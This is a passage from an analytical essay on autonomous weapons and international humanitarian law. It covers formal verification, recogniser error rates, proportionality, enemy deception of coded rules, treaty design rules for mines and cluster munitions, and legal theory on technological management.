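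In Arkin's design, an operator's order to stop could turn into permission to fire if the governor changed its output a moment later. A model checker given the property "never fire after an order to stop" would find that sequence, which a team running ordinary tests might not think to try.

The limit of the method shows in its formulas. An engineer would ideally like to prove

□ ¬bad,

which means that at every future moment, nothing bad happens. Dennis and colleagues prove a different property,

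□ **B** ¬bad,

which means that at every future moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. They say plainly that the guarantee concerns the system's decisions and not its effects on the outside world. A munition that dives at a bus it believes to be a carrier has not violated the property.

They also describe the second formula in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is a weaker requirement than the formula itself. If mud covers the red cross on the armoured ambulance and the munition has no belief about the emblem, it satisfies the wording, because it never believes that it is attacking an ambulance. It still fails the formula, which requires it to believe that the vehicle is not an ambulance. A legal reviewer would need to know which version the engineers had proved.

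Dennis and colleagues had a good reason for limiting their proofs to the system's beliefs. They hold that nobody can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with its surroundings. Any attempt has to simplify the world, and users may never notice the simplifications buried in the model. Their method makes the assumptions explicit. For the munition, the result might be "if every ambulance produces the label 'ambulance', the munition never dives at an ambulance". Logicians can prove this conditional, and testers can then measure how often the "if" part is true.

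Later work keeps the same structure. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, an agent that ranks plans according to an ethical policy people gave it. Model checking confirmed that if Ethan chose a plan that broke a principle, all the other available plans were worse under that policy. The result therefore depended on the policy and on labels showing which principles each plan would affect. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives an example of a typical property to verify, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. It also suggests translating such properties into ordinary language so people without mathematical training can compare them with the requirements. This would help military lawyers.

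Verification also restricts what engineers can build. Sandberg (2016), in *Law-abiding robots?*, points out that engineers who want to prove a robot lawful must give up methods they cannot verify, such as deep neural networks. He was writing about civilian robots, many of which could do without them. The munition needs a learned recogniser to find tanks at all, so its engineers can prove properties of the agent but have to measure how well the recogniser works.

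### A thousand objects, twenty targets

Suppose a brigade's munitions encounter 1,000 objects during a campaign, of which 20 are lawful targets. The recogniser correctly classifies 99 per cent of lawful targets and 99 per cent of other objects, and the munitions strike everything it flags. On average, it flags 19.8 of the 20 lawful targets and 9.8 of the other 980 objects, so about a third of the strikes hit something that is not a lawful target. As in the earlier example of the 200 civilian vehicles, the filter itself makes no error.

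The cause is the small share of lawful targets among the objects, which gives the recogniser 49 chances to make a false alarm for every chance to find a target. Engineers could make the recogniser more cautious, so that it misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms:

| | Right 99% of the time on each kind | Finds 80% of targets, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets struck | 19.8 | 16 |
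| Other objects struck | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 33% | 6% |
| Lawful targets missed | 0.2 | 4 |

The cautious version is much better for civilians, but four targets are missed as a result. A wrong strike is also still possible. If the errors are independent, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the 980 objects triggers a strike. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the engineers would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they had achieved it, they would have to test the recogniser on almost 300,000 non-targets without a mistake.

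The errors are unlikely to be independent, and the test objects may not resemble those in the next war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It adds that developers can cause the problem themselves if they repeatedly adjust a system while testing it only in temperate Europe. The system may then get worse in places that were in its training data but where nobody field-tested it. A figure such as "99 per cent" therefore applies to the place, season and set of vehicles tested, even if the recogniser never changes.

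### Mistaken but lawful, accurate but unlawful

A strike on the wrong object is not always a violation. Under IHL, attackers are judged by the decision they made, in light of what the ICRC describes as information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. Suppose the brigade has watched the road for two days, seen that the police have closed it to civilians, and tested the recogniser well. If a farmer then drives a combine harvester out of a field, and the munition mistakes it for a carrier and kills him, the commander may still have acted lawfully.

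An attack can also be unlawful even if it harms no civilians. Suppose an operator ignores a message that three buses will evacuate a village along the road at 2:15, and launches a munition. The buses are late, and the munition destroys a tank without harming anyone else. The strike was accurate, but the decision to launch may well have been unlawful because the attacker should have expected the buses, and a better camera on the munition would not have corrected that decision.

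Whether a strike is lawful thus depends partly on what someone knew and did beforehand, which the munition cannot sense. The law does not require a weapon that never makes a mistake, but a known error rate is part of what the commander knows. An officer who has seen the first column of the table and launches where most of the traffic is civilian cannot reasonably call the resulting strikes on cars an accident. IHL does not specify how low the error rate must be.

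Lawyers disagree about whether a machine could carry out the assessment. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads Article 57 as requiring a particular analysis, which a weapon may one day perform at least as well as a person. He also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki's view that the focus on human judgement is only a product of the law's history. The ICRC argues that some of these duties expressly apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that people must therefore judge the attack's lawfulness. The wording supports the ICRC on who owes the duty, but is less clear about how much of the work that person may hand to software. Even on Jensen's reading, someone would have to decide whether the software's analysis was good enough to rely on.

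### When holding fire is not enough

Arkin wanted a system whose only possible error was a failure to fire. This makes sense for the prohibitions in the three duties, since holding fire cannot be an attack on a civilian. But IHL also requires armies to act. They must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. They must also search for the wounded after fighting and protect medical units.

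Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Dennis and colleagues' method covers both, again at the level of the agent's beliefs. A filter can enforce a safety property by refusing an action, but it cannot make the rest of the system issue a warning or look for wounded soldiers.

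Many of these duties fall on the army, so people or machines other than the weapon can perform them. The harder cases are those where choosing the weapon is itself the breach. According to the ICRC, if another weapon would feasibly have let the attacker warn civilians, or let a person intervene in time, the rules on precautions may require using that weapon instead. The ICRC also holds that a technical safeguard, such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The munition's filter cannot detect such a breach, because it occurred when someone chose to launch the munition.

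A weapon's refusal to act can itself cause harm. An armed robot guarding the clinic might have a coded rule against shooting within 100 metres of a medical unit. If fighters stormed the building to kill the patients, that rule would stop the robot from defending them. The munition has a similar problem when its battery runs out over a village, because it must come down somewhere and no option is certain to be harmless. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends checking that an agent picks the least bad option in such situations. An engineer can check this for the munition only after someone has ranked the options.

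### One strike or the whole attack

The test of proportionality depends on where one attack ends and the next begins, which lawyers dispute. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, measure the military advantage expected from the attack as a whole. The ICRC treats each occasion when an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, but accepts that connected strikes can share an advantage. It gives the example of loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences. The attack as a whole must still be an event with defined limits, so nobody can justify a strike by its benefit to the war in general.

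A munition that sees only one vehicle can wrongly judge a strike to be excessive or acceptable. Destroying one radar may seem to offer too little military advantage to justify the expected civilian harm, even though it would open the way for the whole assault. Two strikes that are each acceptable alone can also be excessive together. Suppose two power lines supply the clinic, and a tank stands beside each. Each munition could correctly estimate that cutting its line would harm no patients, because the other line would keep the ventilators running. But the ventilators would stop if both munitions struck.

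The brigade could solve part of this problem by giving each munition a fixed budget. If it accepts 1.5 expected civilian deaths for an operation with ten munitions, each may use up to 0.15. The total estimate then cannot exceed 1.5, even if jamming keeps the munitions from communicating. But a munition must then forgo a strike estimated at 0.2 deaths, even when the other nine have found nothing to attack. The budget also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms estimated for each strike, which is not true of the power lines. Someone has to notice that connection before launch and either assign both tanks to the same munition or rule one of them out.

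### An enemy who knows the rule

Testers can measure how often a recogniser confuses harvesters with tanks because harvesters are not disguised as tanks, but an enemy will try to deceive the weapon. If enemy commanders learn about the 100-metre rule, they can park eight tanks, spaced 20 metres apart, on the 160-metre stretch of road where the rule forbids strikes. The coded rule is stricter than IHL, so it protects all of those tanks even though IHL might permit an attack on some of them. It also gives the enemy a reason to bring the fighting closer to the patients.

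Enemies can also make the weapon strike targets they choose. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. If someone shifts the munition's satellite-based position by 150 metres along the road, a tank directly opposite the clinic and 60 metres from it appears to be about 160 metres away. The munition then dives, and its log shows that it obeyed the rule.

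Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, finds nothing new in this. Weaker forces have long pretended to be civilians, and nobody concludes that weapons that can be deceived this way are unlawful. He adds that banning a weapon because it can be deceived would reward the deception. This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not help the strong form of the proposal, because a single successful deception is enough to refute it.

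Copies of the same software share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one munition will probably fool every munition running that version until someone approves an update. A trick that fools one tank crew may fail on the next, who may have heard about it or happen to look more carefully. Keeping the rule secret would delay its discovery, but an enemy can work out much of it by noting where the munitions never strike.

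### Restricting the weapon to easy cases

Engineers can reduce most of these gaps by limiting where and against what the weapon operates. Suppose the brigade in the campaign above launches only where barriers keep civilians out, so the munitions encounter the same 20 targets but only five other objects. With the original 99 per cent recogniser, they hit on average 19.8 targets and 0.05 other objects. About one strike in 400 is then wrong, compared with one in three before. Achieving the same result among all 980 objects would have required a recogniser with a false-alarm rate about 200 times lower.

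Schmitt extends this reasoning even to a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians at all. He argues that it may still be lawful, because people can use it where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. He compares it with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. Armies could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert, but not at cities.

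The ICRC proposes nearly the same practical limits. The treaty it wants would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and ban those that target people. It reports that armies already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way. The remaining dispute is over whether a treaty should make these limits binding everywhere or whether each case can be decided under existing law. Schmitt opposed a ban partly because such weapons existed only as designs, but the ICRC now says they have been deployed.

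Trabucco and Heller propose a similar restriction in *Beyond the Ban*. They write that limiting a weapon to categories that are unquestionably lawful targets would "essentially guarantee" that it respects distinction. The restriction helps a great deal, but the munition still has to recognise individual objects. Even if it may attack only tanks, which are unquestionably lawful targets, its recogniser can mistake a harvester for a tank.

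When a weapon is restricted to places without civilians, civilians are safe mainly because a person chose the place and someone kept them out of it. The filter's coded limits on area and time then keep the weapon there. The strong form of the proposal is therefore closest to true where the software has the fewest legal judgements to make.

### Comparing weapons with soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons often answer that perfection is the wrong standard, because human soldiers also break the law and make mistakes. Arkin's point that a robot has no life to protect is one reason to expect such weapons to do better. Trabucco and Heller list five others that he gives:

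- The weapons' sensors will outperform human eyesight.
- They feel no fear, hatred or exhaustion.
- They do not ignore evidence that contradicts what they expected.
- They combine information from more sources, faster.
- They can report crimes committed by the soldiers around them.

If this saves civilian lives, Arkin thinks that using them could become a moral requirement.

Schmitt gives two examples of human error. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew close to two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, took them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Trabucco and Heller describe American soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook girls and young women cutting grass for armed men, because their sickles looked like guns and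 they had used their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four.

Trabucco and Heller link such errors to psychological research. Soldiers under stress notice less, and those who expect an enemy tend to see one. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. The weapon's software doesn't start with this bias, but it can acquire a similar one if most of the people in its training images are armed.

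Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. That share, 77 per cent, is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight. It doesn't show how often gunners misidentified the vehicles they fired at, which is the figure to compare with the 6 per cent in the table. Their figure for Afghanistan, where they say misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties, doesn't show this either. Their evidence for machines has a similar weakness. The scanner they cite identifies weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but it scans people as they walk through a doorway or turnstile.

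They know the comparison is incomplete, and their article is mainly a plan for carrying it out. For each legal principle, researchers would identify the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers now perform them, estimate how far each could improve, and work out in which situations each does better. To avoid attacking a civilian lorry loaded with building supplies, for instance, an attacker has to recognise it as a vehicle, then as a lorry, then as civilian, and finally see that it isn't carrying ammunition. A machine might be better at the first three tasks and worse at the last.

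Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers there. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He answers the objection that tests cannot anticipate every battlefield by arguing that soldiers' training cannot either, and that machines can train on far more situations.

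His critics deny that the comparison is fair. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because doing so requires understanding human intentions. Sharkey (2012), a roboticist, argued that robots could detect that someone was human but little else about them, that IHL has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that robots lack common sense about the battlefield. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he had also objected that robots could not ensure a proportionate response. Recognition software has since improved enormously, which weakens the point about sensing. Better cameras do not supply the missing definition, however, because that problem lies in the rule itself.

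Heller replies that IHL depends mostly on what soldiers can see, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands, because rules about hidden intentions would be too hard for anyone to follow. Surrender tests this claim. The ICRC points out that no single sign of surrender is agreed in law, and that some states read a white flag as a wish to negotiate. A program can handle that ambiguity by sparing anyone who waves a white flag. A condition that covers a wounded man gesturing incoherently in pain is harder to write. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

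As Heller presents it, Peter Asaro and others want a person involved in each decision to kill because only people can choose not to. This objection does not depend on error rates, so neither a perfect filter nor a favourable comparison with people would answer it. Heller responds that refusing a weapon that kills fewer civilians means accepting more deaths so that people can do the killing.

Comparing error rates can mislead even when the numbers are sound. Suppose human crews make 100 strikes and 10 are wrong, while munitions are wrong only 6 per cent of the time but are so cheap that the brigade makes 500 strikes. The error rate has fallen, but the number of wrong strikes has tripled to 30. Whether this counts as better compliance depends on what the brigade would otherwise have done about the other 400 targets. If it would have left them alone, the cheaper weapon has increased the harm.

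Both sides can also appeal to attackers' legal duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. Trabucco and Heller argue that this duty will require a state to use autonomous weapons if they protect civilians better than its soldiers do. The ICRC says the same duty may require attackers to choose a weapon that a person controls. The two readings are compatible, because the required choice depends on which option would do less harm in the particular attack.

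For a mission among civilians, such as the one on the road, a weapon cannot be made unable to act unlawfully, and the proposal can support only a claim about how often it would do so. The brigade can have engineers prove that the munition will not dive outside its permitted area or hour if its position and clock are correct. For ambulances, buses and surrendering crews, the brigade would need to show how often the munition makes mistakes on roads like this one, and how often the soldiers it replaces would. Trabucco and Heller found that nobody had made such a comparison systematically.

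## Weapons whose design already enforces a rule

Since 1907, treaties have required certain weapons to become harmless after a set time or event. These weapons show how a design required by law performs once armies use it, although they carry no legal rules in software.

### Mines and torpedoes at sea

An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. Drifting mines sank neutral merchant vessels during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, responds with three design rules:

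- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

Each rule depends on something that happens to the weapon itself. A clock can measure the hour, and a switch held closed by the pull of the mooring cable will open when the cable breaks. Neither device has to recognise a ship. The convention applies the strong form of the proposal to these devices, because it states no permitted failure rate. Read literally, it forbids laying even one anchored mine that would stay live after breaking loose.

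The same convention contains rules that no mechanism could apply. Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so whether a mine is legal depends on why someone laid it. According to the convention's entry in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, France and Germany accepted the design rules but entered reservations to Article 2. Other states resisted the design rules. Thailand entered a reservation to the one-hour rule, and the Ottoman delegation declined to commit itself to "improvements that are not yet universally known". Article 6 let states without suitable mines convert their old ones "as soon as possible". A treaty that required verified targeting software would face the same difficulty, because some states could not build it.

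The Dutch Treaty Database shows no renunciations of the convention. China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are all parties, but Russia does not appear on the list. Russia's absence matters because the convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law. The convention's rule is precise because it names one mechanism, the contact mine, but for the same reason it does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise without touching it.

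### Land mines with a limited life

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical limits on failure. It requires two mechanisms in every anti-personnel mine that an army scatters from aircraft, artillery or rockets. Self-destruction blows the mine up. Self-deactivation leaves it in the ground but irreversibly exhausts a part it needs, such as a battery. Manufacturers must design and build the mines so that:

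- no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days
- no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct in the first month, but no more than ten to still work after four months. If 1,000 do fail, deactivation has to disable at least 99 per cent of them. A battery suits this because it runs down even if the self-destruct circuit is broken.

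An army can leave both mechanisms out of anti-personnel mines that it lays by hand if it fences and marks the area, has soldiers watch it, and clears the mines before abandoning it. The protocol therefore allows human supervision to replace a built-in limit for these mines, but not for scattered anti-personnel mines, which often land where nobody could put up a fence.

Neither mechanism affects whom the mine kills while it is live, so a child can set it off as easily as a soldier can. The people who lay the mines still have the three duties in attack, and the design only limits how long their judgement must remain correct.

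States could postpone the self-destruction rules for up to nine years, and China and Belarus did. Parties report to each other on how they meet the technical requirements, but the protocol creates no inspection body. It had 106 parties in 2025, according to the United Nations, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no renunciations. China, India, Russia, Ukraine and the United States are parties.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently left the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines. All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its 30-day and 120-day limits now apply to mines that these states had previously given up.

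### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs called bomblets. Some fail to explode, and these duds can kill people who disturb them years later. Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer duds. Its main fuze works on impact, and if that fails, a slow-burning charge should set off the detonator about 15 seconds after the bomblet arms. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent of M85s became duds, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent. Some governments argued that a future treaty should exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms.

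Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) tried to measure how many had failed. Israel had not released its firing records, so they estimated the number of shells from the empty casing and separate base unit that each one left on the ground, and calculated the number of bomblets from that, at 49 per shell. Clearance teams searched the surface and the soil beneath it for duds. The researchers also counted one dud that had exploded and killed a goat, and those that the Lebanese army had already removed, if they could establish where these had lain.

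Three sites gave firm results:

- 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets, a failure rate of at least 9.6 per cent
- 17 duds from 147 bomblets, or 11.5 per cent
- 6 duds from 49 bomblets, or 12.2 per cent

These figures leave out shells that failed to open properly, because King and colleagues wanted to judge the bomblet alone. Three such shells at the last site left another 43 duds. Including these shells would raise that site's rate to 25 per cent.

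The sample is small and somewhat biased, since clearance teams would not have noticed a strike that left no duds. If bomblets fail independently, counting only shells that left at least one dud would make a true rate of 1 per cent look like about 2.6 per cent. That effect is far too small to explain a rate of 10 per cent. Norway's government, which had launched the negotiations on a ban, paid for the study, but the study left out shells that failed to open, which made the M85 look better.

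Norway had tested 9,408 of its own M85s in 2006 and found 104 duds, or 1.11 per cent. The rate in Lebanon was about nine times higher. The Norwegian test had mostly measured the main fuze, though its result looked like evidence for the self-destruct mechanism. The test range was flat, hard gravel, on which impact fuzes work well, so the self-destruct mechanism had to act only 35 times, and it failed in nine. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent.

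The two fuzes were also not fully independent. The self-destruct charge starts burning only if the bomblet arms, and both fuzes use the same detonator. About half the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon had not armed, so their self-destruct fuzes could not work. In the rest, both fuzes had failed. Arkin's architecture has a similar weakness if its controller and governor rely on the same perception software.

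Israel Military Industries counted only armed duds, on the assumption that unarmed ones are safe. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry in February 2007, ten months before the survey appeared, it gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent. Norwegian researchers tested the assumption by putting 93 unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer for up to half an hour, and 18 exploded. Even counting only armed duds, the rate in Lebanon was about 5 per cent. Switzerland claimed that its modified M85s differed from those used in Lebanon, but King and colleagues answered that the changes did not affect most causes of failure.

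The low figure may also have changed how soldiers used the weapon. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues cite, wrote that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care. Those forces fired 102,802 M85s, which would have left about 760 duds at the assumed rate. A bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean several thousand. His memory is weaker evidence than the Lebanese survey, but it also suggests that the real rate was higher than assumed. A brigade that trusted its munition's legal filter too much could make a similar mistake by launching on a busier road.

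### Required features instead of a failure rate

In May 2008 a diplomatic conference in Dublin adopted the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). Its definition of a cluster munition contains no permitted failure rate. King and colleagues had argued against one, because no test could reproduce the conditions of combat and no international system existed to check the results. The convention instead bans cluster munitions and exempts some weapons by their features. Apart from munitions for purposes such as smoke, flares and air defence, a weapon that releases explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if:

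- it contains fewer than ten of them
- each weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

An inspector can open the shell, count the submunitions and weigh them. The M85, which weighs 292 grams and comes 49 to a shell, fails both the number and weight tests.

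The requirement to detect and engage a single target object bears more directly on autonomous weapons. A submunition that finds its own target after release fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, yet the convention treats this ability as a safeguard, because striking one vehicle does less harm than scattering explosives across a field. The convention does not require that the object be military or that the sensor identify it correctly at any particular rate, so a submunition that homes in on a bus still has the required feature. The ordinary rules of attack determine whether the strike is lawful.

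The convention has started to lose members. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and has since left. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published with the re-released M85 study, reports that other European states are considering leaving too. It cites Lithuania's notification as an example of the claim that improved self-destruct mechanisms now "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded bombs and supports the ban, replies that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. A state that disagrees could publish failure rates measured after combat, like those from the survey in Lebanon.

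Norwegian People's Aid adds that even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, because armies use bomblets in such large numbers. It also lists sensor-fuzed weapons, which seek out individual vehicles, among the alternatives it would prefer states to buy.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, argues that a weapon's qualities, including its effectiveness and novelty, strongly influence whether states will accept limits on it. If he is right, governments may stop supporting even a well-drafted design rule if they come to think they need the weapon.

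### Locks that serve other ends

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming without the correct code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, when it kept many nuclear weapons in allied countries and wanted to prevent their use without the president's authority. The condition is simple because a code either matches or doesn't, but a match establishes only that the proper authority has released the weapon. The lock would stop a thief or a rogue officer, but it would still open for an unlawful attack on a city if the correct code were entered. The digital signature on the munition's rules has the same limit.

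The Chinese manufacturer DJI built software into its civilian drones that compared their position with a map and prevented flight in restricted areas, such as those around major airports. Technically, this is very close to the 100-metre limit around the clinic. In January 2025, DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, though the drones could still determine their position. The company explained that the operator is responsible for flying lawfully. American law had not required the blocks, so DJI could remove them on its own.

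### What targeting rules lack

The table compares these devices with two limits on the munition from the earlier example.

| Safeguard | What it tests | Permitted failure rate | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored naval mine | Whether the mooring has broken | None stated | Hague Convention VIII |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | How much time has passed | 10% at 30 days, 1 in 1,000 at 120 days | Amended Protocol II |
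| Exempt submunition | Whether a target is present, and whether it should destroy or deactivate itself | None stated | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
| Permissive action link | Whether the code is correct | No treaty figure | National policy |
| DJI's no-fly software | Position on a map | None stated | The company, until 2025 in the United States |
| The munition's area and hour | Position and time | None stated | The brigade's orders |
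| The munition's rule on ambulances | Whether a vehicle is an ambulance | None stated | IHL, which names no design |

Only Amended Protocol II combines a physical condition with a permitted failure rate. A treaty could do the same for the area and hour in which a munition may arm. For example, it could require that no more than one munition in 1,000 be able to arm ten minutes after its hour ends. Engineers could test that with a clock, and could model the backup on the deactivating battery.

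An equivalent rule for ambulances would be much harder to write. The mine's timer works the same way whatever is happening around it, but the munition has to classify a vehicle from a camera image, so any guarantee about ambulances depends on the sensors being right. A permitted error rate would also have to specify the vehicles, weather, light and enemy deception it covers, because each of these changes the rate. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet to set such a limit.

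Strikes on the wrong vehicle are also harder to count than failed bomblets. A failed bomblet stays on the ground, where a clearance team can find it, and the shell's base unit helps to show how many others worked. A munition that strikes the wrong vehicle destroys itself and much of the evidence. Investigators may have to find out who was inside a burnt carrier and whether it bore a red cross. To calculate a false-alarm rate, they would also need to know how many civilian vehicles the munition detected but did not attack, and those vehicles leave no wreckage. A survey like the one in Lebanon would therefore depend on recordings, which the army that launched the munition would probably control.

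The gap between tests and combat could matter even more for a recogniser than for a fuze. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, about 6 per cent of the cautious recogniser's strikes were wrong. If its false-alarm rate rose ninefold in combat, as the M85's failure rate did, it would strike about nine wrong objects along with 16 lawful targets, and more than a third of its strikes would be wrong. The M85 study does not show that a recogniser would get worse by the same factor. It might do better, or it might do worse if an enemy tried to deceive it. But the M85 was a mechanical device built to a high standard, and its test results were still a poor guide to its performance in Lebanon.

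## The difference between obeying a law and being unable to break it

A scattered mine whose battery has run down can no longer kill anyone, but it does not obey Amended Protocol II, because only someone who could break a rule can obey it. The state that bought the mine did obey, because it could have bought mines that stay live for decades. Since the 1990s, legal theorists have been asking what happens to law when designers likewise make it impossible for people to commit a forbidden act.

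### Carts that stay on the path

Scorecards used to ask golfers to keep their carts at least 30 feet from greens and tees, according to the GolfPass opinion piece *Ban GPS systems in golf carts*. Nearly everyone complied, and the club could warn the others or take their carts away. Some courses have since fitted carts with satellite positioning and invisible no-go zones. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) gives the example of a cart that cannot leave its designated path. A golfer in an ordinary cart may stay off the green out of respect for the greenkeeper, from habit, or because the club secretary is watching, but the new cart stays on its path whatever the golfer's reasons.

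The theory began with computer networks. In 1998 Joel Reidenberg, an American legal scholar, used the name "Lex Informatica" for information policy that technology puts into effect. Lessig compared software with the architecture of a building. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) find in both writers the idea that code limits people to options that someone has fixed beforehand, often only one. Brownsword extended it from networks to physical things such as carts and buildings.

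A rule sets out what people ought to do, while a design determines what they can do. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) illustrates the two approaches with the drone that closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. Some people wanted stricter rules, and the British government widened the no-fly zone to three miles. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there.

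Technology can also support a rule without replacing it, as a speed warning does in a car. *The regulatory environment*, a chapter of Brownsword's 2019 book *Law, Technology and Society*, gives the example of a shop alarm that sounds when a customer leaves with unpaid goods. The shop would be using technological management only if its exit doors stayed shut until the customer paid.

Brownsword also distinguishes paper options, which the rules allow, from practical options, which a person can actually take. A written speed limit removes only the paper option, because the driver can still go faster. Technological management removes the practical option and may leave the paper option in place.

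The munition on the road fits the sequence that *The regulatory environment* describes. The brigade believes nobody should strike close to the clinic. Instead of putting that belief into a written order, it has engineers build it into the arming circuit. The weapon then will not arm for a strike within 100 metres of the clinic, and the operator may never learn why. How openly people debate the belief, or the decision to build it in, varies between regulators.

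### Whether a barrier is a norm

A norm is a standard for how people should behave, and theorists disagree about whether a barrier can be one. Mireille Hildebrandt, a leading writer on law and computing, thinks it can. By Ződi and Bódig's account, she holds that a technology has its own normativity if it invites, enforces, inhibits or rules out some behaviour, even if nobody intended that effect. She distinguishes technology that regulates behaviour from technology that constitutes it. A golf cart that beeps near the green only regulates, because the golfer can drive on, while one that stops there is constitutive, much as the rules of chess define a bishop's move rather than recommend it.

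Brownsword disagrees. He holds that a design which removes a choice no longer works as a norm, because it doesn't engage anyone's reasoning about what to do.

Ződi and Bódig accept part of Brownsword's view. For them, guidance is normative only while people can still fail to comply, so the golfer in the new cart is not following a norm. But someone has to program the cart's path, so the new rule guides the people responsible for its settings instead of the golfers. The design is still normative for those people, because they have a choice, and calling it "non-normative" leaves them out. Ződi and Bódig object similarly to Hildebrandt's idea of a norm that nobody issued, which they find plausible only if one ignores what the designers intended.

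Ződi and Bódig also think other theorists exaggerate how much is changing. The legal theorist William Lucy has announced the "death of law". In their summary, Lucy argues that modern law treats the people it addresses as identical, judges them by the same general standards and accepts few excuses. In his view, technological management has none of these features, and he expects it to displace law that has them. Ződi and Bódig reply that his description fits older fields such as contract and criminal law. Modern states also make many technical rules, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, which control conduct in advance and leave less to argue about in court. A lock has more in common with these rules than with a criminal statute. Law has also always relied on physical barriers such as walls, which make it unnecessary to prohibit what they prevent.

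Lucy's answer to the point about designers is that machine learning may reduce even their part in what the technology does. Ződi and Bódig call this hypothetical at best, but they accept that the basic concepts would fail if nobody were responsible any longer for how the technology affects people. Brownsword, whose own forecast is milder than Lucy's, expects that by 2061 technological management will exist alongside legal, moral and social norms.

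Ződi and Bódig's case against exaggeration is convincing for golf carts, but it does not consider public international law. Within a country, the state can regulate the club that programs the cart. When a state builds a lock into a weapon, it is itself bound by the rule, so it is in the position of both the club and the golfer. Guidance still moves from the soldier to the defence ministry, as their argument predicts, but IHL has no regulator above the ministry comparable to the state above the club.

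### Whose options disappear

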